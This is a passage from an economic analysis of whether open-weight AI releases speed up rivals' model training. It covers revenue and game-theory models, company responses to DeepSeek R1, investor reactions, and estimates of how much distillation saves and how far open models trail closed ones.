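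Assuming that the routes are independent probably makes the estimated waits too short. A shortage of chips, for example, could slow a follower's own research and delay other developers' open-weight models at the same time. If the two routes in the table's second row always sped up or slowed down together, the expected wait would be six months, the same as for the faster route alone, instead of four. A constant rate is also unrealistic for a developer's own research, because a training run that takes three months can't succeed in the first week. The estimates also assume that a substitute is either adequate or not, while in practice a developer can often start with a slightly worse one.

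Even so, the example illustrates how developers with fewer alternatives gain more from a release. A developer willing to break a closed model's terms can use all three routes, and the release saves it two months. A developer that obeys those terms can only do its own research or use other releases, so it saves four months. A university that can't train a large model can only use other releases, and it saves six months.

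## How a release changes rivals' reasons to train

The waiting times above assume that a release doesn't change how much rivals want to train, but it might. If customers switch to a free model, a rival earns less from building a better one. But if the release makes training cheaper or brings a follower close to the leaders, a large training run may look more worthwhile.

Economic arguments suggest that an open-weight release could either speed up or slow down rivals' training, and the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger. Companies have responded to these releases by bringing launches forward, cutting prices and publishing their own weights. There is far less evidence that they changed how fast they trained models.

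### Lost revenue and the case for an upgrade

In a May 2024 essay, *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata) argues that better open models either reduce a closed developer's incentive to race or leave it unchanged. She considers one company that sells a closed model to *n* identical customers, who could instead use an open model for free. She assumes that developers spend their training money efficiently, so a model that cost more to train is better, and she ignores the cost of running models.

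Let *f*(*x*) be what a model that cost *x* to train is worth to a customer each day. If the best open model cost *x* and the company's model cost a larger amount *y*, customers pay only for the difference. Over *m* days the company earns:

revenue = *nm* × [*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)]

A better open model raises *x*, which lowers the company's revenue, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the company's reason to upgrade. If the company replaces its model with one that cost *z*, it earns an extra *nm* × [*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)]. This formula doesn't include *x* because the open model reduces revenue by the same amount whether or not the company upgrades.

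The result changes if the open model overtakes the company's current one. Suppose that after *k* days the open model improves to a training cost of *x*′, which is more than *y* but less than *z*. A company that hasn't upgraded then earns nothing, because customers can get something better free. A company that has upgraded still earns something, but less than before. The gain from upgrading is now:

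gain = *nk* × [*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*)] + *n*(*m* − *k*) × [*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*′)]

Taylor gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Here *f* is the base-10 logarithm, so a tenfold increase in training cost adds 1 to the model's daily value. There is one customer and the period is 100 days. The open model cost 100, the company's current model cost 1,000, and the upgrade costs 10,000.

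| Open model | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Improves to 500 after day 50 | 65 | 165 | 100 |
| Improves to 3,000 after day 50 | 50 | 126 | 76 |

The improvement to 500 costs the company 35 in revenue but doesn't affect its reason to upgrade. The improvement to 3,000 reduces the gain from upgrading by about a quarter. A smaller upgrade, to 2,000, would lose half its value (from 30 to 15), because the open model would overtake the upgraded model too. In this example, the prospect of a strong release discourages small upgrades more than large ones.

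Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by months. They rarely overtake a frontier developer that replaces its best model several times a year, so releases should have little effect on that developer's incentive to upgrade. Releases should matter more to closed developers that are behind the best open model or only just ahead of it.

The formula probably exaggerates how much revenue closed developers lose, because it implies that customers pay nothing extra for a closed model that is only as good as an open one. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two papers which found that open models cost customers 70% to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. Closed developers were still selling at the higher prices, perhaps because switching takes work or because customers value the service that comes with the model.

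### When the release also makes training cheaper

Taylor compares revenues without subtracting the cost of training. She also lists several factors she leaves out, the first being that open models might make closed ones easier to train. The following extension, which isn't hers, adds that factor.

Suppose that the release reduces the cost of the upgrade by *S*. It strengthens the incentive to upgrade if this saving is larger than the fall in the gain:

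*S* > *n*(*m* − *k*) × [*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*y*)]

In the example, the right-hand side is 50 × 0.477, or about 24. The release therefore gives the company more reason to upgrade if it cuts the company's training costs by more than 24, and less reason if it cuts them by less.

One customer could not pay for a training run that costs 10,000, so a realistic version needs more. With 100 customers and no improvement in the open model, the upgrade would just cover its cost. To make up for the lost revenue, the release would have to cut the training cost by about 2,400, or 24%. With 200 customers, it would have to cut the cost by 48%. With more than about 420, even free training would not make up for the lost revenue.

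A company with many customers may train the new model anyway. For a company with 200 customers, the upgrade still brings in about 15,200 after the open model improves, well above its cost. If the release didn't lower training costs, it would make the upgrade unprofitable only for a company with 100 to 131 customers. Releases are therefore more likely to change the plans of developers that are unsure whether a training run will pay for itself.

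On these numbers, followers have more to gain than leaders because they have fewer customers to lose and can reuse more of what others release. But the result depends on an invented value function, and a different one could change the threshold substantially.

The help also has to arrive in time. In the example, the company upgrades at once, but the better open model only appears on day 50. The threshold of 24 applies if the company can use the new methods from the start, perhaps because the open developer published a technical report early. If it has to wait for the weights, it also loses 50 days of extra revenue, and the saving would have to reach about 74 per customer for the upgrade to be as attractive as it was without the release. A developer that expects a very useful release might therefore delay its own training run.

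### Reasons to race that have little to do with revenue

Readers of Taylor's essay objected that governments care more about strategic advantage than sales. A government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up may spend its money on other things, but it may decide to join the race if an open-weight release brings its researchers close to the leaders. It might also believe that the first country to gain a large enough lead will win a military or economic contest outright, so that even a small change in its position could matter a great deal. The objection is serious because lost sales would hardly matter to such a government. How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether releases change governments' views of their chances.

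Other readers doubted that developers respond to falling profits as quickly as the analysis implies. Founders of AI companies tend to be very confident that they will succeed, so they may keep training long after the expected profits have shrunk, while a strong open model pushes them to stay ahead of it. AI Impacts points out that many people may be building AI very fast even though this isn't the best strategy for themselves. A release could therefore speed up training by overconfident companies even if it made training less profitable.

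Prestige could have a similar effect. A developer might prefer slower AI progress but still want to have the best open model, because that attracts attention, staff and future customers. When a rival releases a better one, the developer has a reason to train its next model sooner. A closed developer that is reluctant to push the frontier might train only enough to stay slightly ahead of the best open model, in which case every improvement in the open model would lead to another training run.

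The remaining objection is that Taylor assumes a monopoly, while several companies sell closed models. She accepts that this assumption is flawed, but argues that competition would tend to weaken the incentive to train, because two companies with equally good models would undercut each other until they charged almost nothing. In practice, models differ in what they do best, so she suggests treating each speciality as a small monopoly.

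But a company can also escape a price war by training a better model. Suppose that two companies in the example each have a closed model that cost 1,000, so both earn almost nothing. If one upgrades to a model that costs 10,000, it earns 100, the same amount the monopolist gained from upgrading. An open model that cost less than 1,000 makes no difference to either company, because their customers already have a better alternative. With several closed developers, an open release that is worse than all of their models should therefore have even less effect on revenue than in Taylor's version.

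UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic study in which companies might all prefer a slower and safer race, but none can easily slow down alone. If one credibly commits to moving more cautiously, the others should slow down too. The same logic suggests that companies could speed up if a rival looks faster than expected. A surprisingly good model might have that effect whether it is open-weight or closed.

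### Games in which developers choose how much to publish

Economists and computer scientists have also studied openness with game theory, which analyses how each player's best choice depends on what the others do. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, describe a race in which each developer decides whether to open its model. Opening moves the developer forward, because outsiders contribute improvements and good researchers want to join. It also moves rivals forward, because they can study the model and build on it. Each developer wants to maximise its lead:

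payoff = own position − best rival's position

A developer benefits from releasing its model's weights if the release moves it forward by more than it moves its best rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers are at positions 100, 95 and 70. If the last developer releases its weights, it moves forward by 5, the middle developer by 3 and the leader by 1. Its distance from the leader shrinks from 30 to 26, so it benefits from the release. If the leader released its weights, it might also move forward by 5 while the middle developer moved forward by 8. The leader's advantage would shrink from 5 to 2, so it keeps its weights closed.

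Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers far behind have the most reason to open their models, since a weak model does little to help the leaders. Open-weight developers have mostly been behind the frontier, which fits this conclusion. But in the game they analyze, each developer's own progress is fixed in advance and its only choice is how much to publish, so the result doesn't show whether a release makes rivals train more.

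In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, a release would have no effect on training even if developers could choose how hard to train. The payoff is a simple difference, though they describe the race as winner-takes-all, so one more step forward is worth the same to a developer whatever its rivals have released. Taylor's first result has the same cause. A release changes the reward for further progress only if the payoff changes slope or jumps somewhere. In Taylor's second case, the slope changes when the open model overtakes the company's product, because revenue can't fall below zero. The payoff jumps for a government that thinks a large enough lead wins everything.

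Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study how openness affects companies that build products on other developers' models. In the first period of their scenario, an established developer sets a fee for its model and decides how much information and how many tools to publish, and a product company adapts the model for its users. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model, and the product company decides whether to switch.

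Publishing more makes the established developer's model easier to adapt, which brings in more business at first. But it also helps the product company adapt the newcomer's model later. Against this, the product company has gained experience with the original model that would be worth less after a switch. If both developers charge the same low fee in the second period, it stays with the original as long as:

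*kQ* ≥ *η*

Here *Q* is the effort the customer has put into adapting the model, *k* is how much the customer's experience helps, and *η* is how much the developer has published. For one set of values that Xu and colleagues use in a chart, *η* can be as high as 1.5. If *k* is 0.1, the developer can charge its high fee at first and still keep the customer only if *η* is no more than 0.14. If the developer were fully open and charged that fee, the customer would switch to the newcomer.

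The developer's best choice depends on *k*, how much experience matters. If experience matters little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer holds information back to keep the customer. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and can publish more again. Forcing the developer to publish everything can then backfire, because it may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, and the customer may put less work into adapting the model at first.

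A release can make it easier for a newcomer to win the releaser's customers, and so make a competing model more profitable. Taylor's analysis doesn't include this reason to train. Xu and colleagues don't estimate how much extra training it would cause. They leave out research spending and assume the models are about equally capable.

Other formal work also focuses on the developer that publishes. *Open Sourcing GPTs* describes a company that must choose between opening its model, which speeds up technical progress, and licensing it for immediate profit. It also finds that for-profit organisations are 14% to 18% less likely than others to open a model. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also treats openness as a competitive choice, and examines how developers adjust it when regulators define what counts as open source. These papers help explain why companies publish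 weights, but the theory largely doesn't cover how rivals change their training in response.

### OpenAI's response to DeepSeek-R1

A week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called it impressive and promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models (Axios, *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*, 2025). He also wrote "We will pull up some releases", but said that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*).

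Releasing a model earlier is different from training it faster. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and plans to launch it in June. If the company launches in April instead because a rival has released a model, customers get its model two months earlier, but the company hasn't trained anything sooner. To speed up training, it would have to start its next run earlier, give that run more compute or find a better method.

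Altman's promise seems to have been about launch dates. BGR, a technology news site, guessed that he meant o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, R1 affected when customers could use a model that OpenAI had largely finished. His remark about the roadmap also suggests that OpenAI's research plans changed little. But he was speaking in public while investors were worrying about DeepSeek, so he had a reason to sound unconcerned. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, warns that self-interest has shaped all sides of the debate about open models.

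R1 doesn't seem to have persuaded Altman that OpenAI needed less compute, either. The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* says he appeared to reject the idea that future advances would be cheaper.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary economic analysis by Qi, assumes that a model improves with development time but that companies gain from launching first. A company under pressure to launch may therefore cut development short and release a worse model.

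Earlier launches could still speed up later training indirectly, because the company starts earning money from the model sooner and rivals can start distilling it sooner. If closed developers respond to open releases by launching sooner, the lag between closed and open models will also appear to grow when researchers measure it from launch dates, even though nobody has trained a model any faster.

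The investor Tunguz (2026) argues that open models speed up the whole market by repeatedly catching up with closed ones. He points out that OpenAI has halved its costs of running models and that Moonshot has introduced a new form of attention. His clearest example of a push to train better models is the industry "redoubling to catch up" with Anthropic's Fable. But Fable is closed, so this is evidence that competition speeds up training, not that open weights do.

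### Baidu's turn to open weights

Baidu, a Chinese company, responded more drastically to DeepSeek by shifting its Ernie model to open source. It had launched one of the first rivals to ChatGPT, but by January 2025 its Ernie chatbot had only 13 million monthly users, while DeepSeek had 33.7 million and ByteDance's Doubao had 78.6 million, according to Silicon UK's *Baidu Shifts Ernie AI Model To Open Source*. Baidu was charging 49.90 yuan (£5.49) a month for access to its models.

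In February, Baidu announced that it would publish the weights of its next model, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that it had learned from DeepSeek that publishing a model speeds up its adoption (Li Dan, TMTPost, 2025). In March, Baidu made its chatbot free several weeks earlier than planned, and it also built R1 into its search engine, according to Fortune (2025). On 30 June, it published ten versions of Ernie 4.5, the largest with 424 billion parameters (South China Morning Post, *Baidu the latest to join open-source movement with Ernie 4.5 models*, 2025).

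The end of the subscription fee fits Taylor's argument that a strong open model reduces what customers will pay. DQ India's *China’s open-source AI push expands after DeepSeek* repeats a press report that open models from large Chinese companies had cut the cost of using large models by 60% to 80%. But Baidu was under pressure from Doubao as well as R1, because Doubao had far more users than DeepSeek.

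None of this shows that Baidu trained models faster. Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, so it had probably started work on it before R1 appeared. R1 influenced Baidu's licence and perhaps its prices, and it gave Baidu's search engine a model that Baidu didn't have to train.

Baidu's decision gave other developers another set of weights to use. Huawei announced the same day that it was opening its Pangu models. If one release prompts others, its total effect on later training could exceed what developers gain from that model alone. It is hard to say how much credit DeepSeek deserves for these releases, since Alibaba's Qwen models were already popular with developers before R1.

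### Meta's changes of course

In April 2026, Meta broke with its open-weight Llama line by launching the closed Muse Spark. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said then that the Muse family would later include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August, alongside Muse Glimmer, Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active per token. The title of Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), shows the company's ambition to lead US developers of open-weight models.

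Zuckerberg presented this partly as a response to Chinese releases. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he argued in an essay published with Muse Glimmer that American open models should be the best in the world. This supports the objection that developers want the best open model for reasons other than direct revenue. It also suggests that some releases make a rival more willing to publish its own models.

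Meta had other reasons to change course. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* cites the rising cost of running AI and business customers' desire for control over their models. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark was weak in coding and agentic work in April. Meta therefore closely fits Mladenovic and colleagues' description of a trailing developer, which gains from openness because it has little lead to protect.

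Shortly before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The company evidently sees some advantage in keeping its best model closed.

As with Baidu, these decisions were mainly about publication. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark extra safety training, but that is a small task compared with training a new model. Competition from China may have affected how much Meta spends on its next models, but these announcements don't show whether it did.

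### What investors seemed to expect

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a record fall that commentators attributed to DeepSeek's R1. Investors apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train good models cheaply. But cheaper training also lets developers build better models with the same chips, so the fall doesn't show that R1 reduced training. Axios says that R1 alarmed Meta, but Meta's large spending plans for 2026 don't show whether R1 changed how much the company invested.

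*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examines 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It tracks US government bond yields, the annual return investors get from lending to the government, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The gap was 0.27 to 0.30 points, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. The rise around open releases was less certain on its own.

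Yields can rise because companies want to borrow more. According to the study, open models might cause this by letting more kinds of companies invest in AI, including some that rely more on borrowing than the big technology companies, which can pay for much of their investment themselves. If some of the new borrowers trained models, open releases would be increasing the total amount of training, but the borrowers could equally be buying computers to run existing models. Other possible explanations in the study are that investors expected faster economic growth or greater danger from open models, or that the release dates coincided with other news.

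The study found no consistent difference between models near the frontier and models further behind, or between Chinese open models and others. That makes it less likely that the gap between open and closed releases simply reflects the models' quality or origin, though other differences could still explain it.

Share prices are a more direct test of whether investors expect open models to hurt closed developers. If they do, shares in companies such as Google and Microsoft should do worse around open releases than around closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, shares in both companies did worse around open releases, as did shares in Nvidia, Amazon and Meta, which was itself publishing open models. When the study included 2025, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases than around closed ones, and many of the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance. OpenAI and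 Anthropic, which depend most on selling access to closed models, were not publicly traded in those years.

Even clear results from share prices would show only how investors expected profits to change. As Taylor's first case shows, a company can lose revenue to an open model and still have just as much reason to train the next one. A better test would compare the compute rivals committed to new training runs in the months after open releases with the compute they committed after closed ones, but developers rarely publish those figures.

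## Estimating the size of the effect

Researchers can't measure the effect of open-weight releases directly, because there is no otherwise identical AI industry without them to compare against. They have instead estimated how much compute some kinds of help save, how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how fast the best models improve. Combining these estimates gives rough ranges for the effect, and the range for frontier developers includes zero.

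### Converting compute into months

The conversion from compute to time given at the start counted only the growth of a developer's compute. Developers also get more out of the same compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. With *g* now standing for the yearly growth factor of effective compute, the conversion for a compute multiplier of *m* is:

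years saved = ln(*m*) ÷ ln(*g*)

Compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an online essay, lists three estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency, ranging from just under threefold to fourfold. Multiplying five for compute by three for efficiency gives *g* = 15. Cursor's multiplier of 1.33 for Composer 2 then corresponds to ln 1.33 ÷ ln 15 = 0.105 years, or 1.3 months.

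The table shows the months saved under this assumption and two others.

| Compute multiplier | Compute grows 5×, efficiency 3× (*g* = 15) | Compute grows 5×, efficiency 10× (*g* = 50) | Compute fixed, efficiency grows 3× (*g* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 25.2 |

Even large reductions in compute save a fast-growing developer relatively few months, because it would soon have had the extra compute anyway. In the earlier example, with fourfold growth in compute alone, a multiplier of 2 saved six months. With *g* = 15, it saves about three.

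The same help saves almost two and a half times as many months for a developer whose compute is fixed, such as a university with one cluster of chips. Without the help, that developer would have to wait for better methods or train for longer. If a run takes three months with help that has a multiplier of 3, the same chips would need nine months without it, so the help saves at most six months, not the twelve in the table. Export controls on chips may put some Chinese developers between the cases of fixed and fast-growing compute.

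The main uncertainty is *g*. Epoch AI's best guess in *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If compute grows fivefold a year, *g* is between 10 and 250, and a multiplier of 3 corresponds to between 2.4 and 5.7 months. The growth in compute is also uncertain, because the fivefold figure is an average since 2020 for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, though a dollar also buys more computing power each year.

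An even higher estimate comes from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute required falls about 60-fold a year. The estimate depends partly on subjective weights for different capability levels. With fivefold growth in compute, *g* would be 300 and a multiplier of 3 would be worth only 2.3 months.

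But a figure like this is a poor choice for *g*. Models that catch up cheaply often do so by learning from stronger models, including released ones, so their rapid progress already includes some of the help we are trying to estimate. Dividing by it would underestimate that help. The right value is how fast a developer's effective compute would grow without open-weight releases, which nobody has measured. The rest of this section uses *g* = 15.

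### How much distillation saves

The best-known estimate of what followers gain from stronger models comes from an April 2026 essay by Epoch AI, which concluded that training on a stronger model's outputs probably narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times but doesn't close it. If "several" means three to five, the conversion gives a gain of about five to seven months.

One of the essay's three pieces of evidence is DeepSeek's use of R1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. To match the distilled models' scores by ordinary pretraining, a developer would have needed several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times as much or more on the MATH benchmark. This large difference suggests that the saving depends mostly on what one measures. As shown earlier, the distilled models also got worse at following instructions and using tools, so the saving for a model with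 broad abilities would be smaller than either figure.

These students learned from R1's text, so this part of the evidence doesn't depend on having R1's weights. A footnote in the essay is wrong that they learned from its token probabilities.

Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. It is the most relevant of the three cases because the Allen Institute used the outputs of released models to train it. But the institute also selected the training data carefully and did much else differently, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

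The last case is OpenAI's small models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini in only about 56% of comparisons. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini 145.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best score on the index rises about 14 points a year, so the small model was roughly four months behind the large one. That is a small loss for a much cheaper model, although the mini models are worse at recalling facts. OpenAI has not published the mini models' size or training compute, and it could use its own teacher models in ways that no outsider can.

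These cases aren't directly comparable, because Olmo 3 saved tokens and OpenAI's models saved parameters, and neither saving translates exactly into compute. Much larger figures exist for older models. DistilBERT, which Hugging Face distilled from Google's openly released language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the compute, a saving of about 33-fold. But DistilBERT was tiny by today's standards, and it was tested on a narrower range of tasks than people now expect a language model to handle.

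Epoch AI's estimate also doesn't measure what open-weight releases add, because it covers what a follower could save by using frontier models, and most of those are closed. Its main recent example is Anthropic's accusation that Chinese developers trained on Claude's answers. A follower with access to a closed model like Claude could get the same saving without any open-weight release.

### How far open-weight models trail

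It is much easier to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models than how much they speed up the training of later ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023 (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied a lot, and it briefly disappeared in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

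Both figures depend on a generous definition of catching up. In the 2026 analysis, an open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the benchmark data. If its score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. The average gap of 8 points supports the longer figure, since the frontier rises 14 points a year and takes nearly seven months to gain that much.

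The answer also depends on the test. Several organisations compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. They include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The first row, from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), uses Artificial Analysis's general index.

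| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| General capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |

AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other skills, and calls the evidence from long attacks weaker because it comes from fewer tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, was six to seven months behind. The gap may have grown again, but Epoch AI used a different index of cyber skills, so it is hard to say.

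Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily for well-known tests. CAISI saw signs of this in GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test. Part of the difference on private tests may also arise because people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open-weight models in a slightly worse form.

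### Why the lag doesn't show how much releases help

A follower's lag depends on how much less compute it has than the leader, as well as on any help. If the leader has *R* times as much compute, and the follower has an advantage in efficiency of *h*, then:

lag in years = ln(*R* ÷ *h*) ÷ ln(*g*)

In this formula, *h* covers everything that raises the follower's efficiency more than the leader's. Help that both receive equally, such as a published design that both adopt, cancels out.

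Still, the formula gives a rough idea of how large the followers' advantage could be. Epoch AI's essay describes a gap in compute of about tenfold between frontier developers and their compute-poor rivals. Individual models show a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Kimi K2.5 5.8 × 10²⁴, a ratio of 11, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. With *R* = 10 and no advantage in efficiency, followers would be 10.2 months behind. Since they are closer than that on most tests, something makes up the difference:

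| Lag | Effective-compute gap | Implied advantage in efficiency (*h*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 months | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 months | 9.5 | 1.0 |

Epoch AI's two figures for the lag, four and six months, imply that followers are between two and a half and four times as efficient as leaders. This is close to the estimate for distillation, but only weakly supports it. If the lag is eight months or more, as private tests suggest, most of the advantage disappears. With *g* = 50 instead of 15, an eight-month lag would mean that followers are less efficient than leaders.

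Open-weight releases account for only some of *h*. Followers also distil closed models, copy methods that the leaders announced, have good ideas of their own, and tune their models for benchmarks. But followers may have disadvantages that hide part of the help. For example, Epoch AI thinks that frontier developers probably have the best researchers.

Released models can still be useful to the leading developers when the lag is large, since a small, cheap model is often good enough to filter text or grade answers. The lag is also an average over many skills. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 in competition mathematics and graduate-level science, but far behind it in programming. A frontier developer that is weak in one area could benefit from training on the outputs of a model that is stronger there but worse overall. Released models can also be much cheaper to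 run. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The saving for a frontier developer is nevertheless likely to be small. Suppose that preparing data and grading answers takes 10% of its compute, and that released models cut this in half. The developer then needs 95% as much compute, a multiplier of about 1.05. With *g* = 15, that saves 0.2 months, or about a week. Both figures are invented. The saving would be even smaller for most frontier developers, because they have small models of their own that could do the same work.

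### Looking for an effect at the frontier

If released models helped frontier developers a great deal, frontier progress might have sped up as the releases got better. Open-weight models improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, from 133 for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 152 for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. In the same period, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, OpenAI and others released strong open-weight models.

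The best score overall has also risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro seven months later and, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, 166 for GPT-6 Astra six months after that. There is no sign of a large acceleration, and small differences between the two periods mean little because the scores come from slightly different editions of the index.

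The index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, whereas non-reasoning models had been rising by 6. The faster rise began with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which were closed, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. Open-weight releases therefore can't have started it, though they might have helped to sustain it.

This is fairly good evidence against a very large and growing effect on the frontier, but only weak evidence against a small one. Suppose released models gave frontier developers a multiplier that climbed from 1 to 3 over two years. The frontier would end up nearly 6 points higher than without them, a lead of almost five months. Its slope would be about 3 points a year steeper during that time, which would probably be visible if nothing else had changed. If the multiplier climbed only to 1.1, the gain would be half a point, which is too small to detect because the confidence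 interval for a single model such as GPT-5.5 is about 10 points wide.

A constant effect would not change the slope, however large it was. If releases always cut frontier developers' compute needs by the same factor, every model would arrive earlier by the same number of months. Researchers have published models and methods for as long as language models have existed, so some of the effect may have been present from the start.

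Other changes could also have hidden an effect. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If capabilities kept rising at the same rate while the supply of new chips grew more slowly, something else must have made up the difference. Released models are one candidate, along with longer RL, better data, and AI tools that speed up research. Companies also keep using the chips they already own, so slower growth in sales takes time to affect training.

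The index is an imperfect measure. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so the real frontier may have moved faster than the scores. It also changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, so later scores may not be comparable with the ones used here. Releases could also make training cheaper while weakening some companies' reasons to train, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

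### Ranges for three kinds of developer

To find what releases add, one has to compare the help they give with the help a developer would otherwise have had:

net multiplier = multiplier with the release ÷ multiplier with the best substitute

If a released teacher model gives a multiplier of 3 and the next-best teacher gives 2.5, the net multiplier is 1.2, which saves 0.8 months rather than the 4.9 months implied by a multiplier of 3. The saving also can't exceed the time the developer would have waited for an equally good substitute.

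The table applies this to the three kinds of developer, with followers divided into those that also train on closed models' outputs and those that don't. None of the figures is measured. Those marked "inferred" are calculated from published numbers and assumptions, and those marked "guessed" are judgements that fit the evidence but aren't established by it. The figures in months assume *g* = 15, except the upper figure in the last column of the first row, which is a guess at how long it takes to learn to pretrain a model.

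| Developer | Multiplier before subtracting substitutes | Months saved by one typical strong release | Months saved by all open-weight releases together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product company that adapts a model | 1.2 to 7 (inferred) | 0 to 2 (inferred) | 1 to 12 (guessed) |
| Follower that also distils closed models | about 3 (guessed) | under 1 (guessed) | 0 to 2 (guessed) |
| Follower that does not | about 3 (guessed) | 0 to 2 (guessed) | 1 to 5 (guessed) |
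| Frontier developer | 1 to 1.2 (guessed) | close to 0 (guessed) | 0 to 1 (guessed) |

For product companies, the multipliers run from Cursor's figure for Composer 2.5 to the one calculated for a developer that takes Olmo 3's base model and repeats only the later training stages. The estimate for a single release compares Kimi K2.5 with Cursor's alternatives. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2, GLM-5 146.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 146.5. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the other two were about a month and a half behind. The range for a single release starts at zero because the scores are too uncertain to be sure that K2.5 was better at all.

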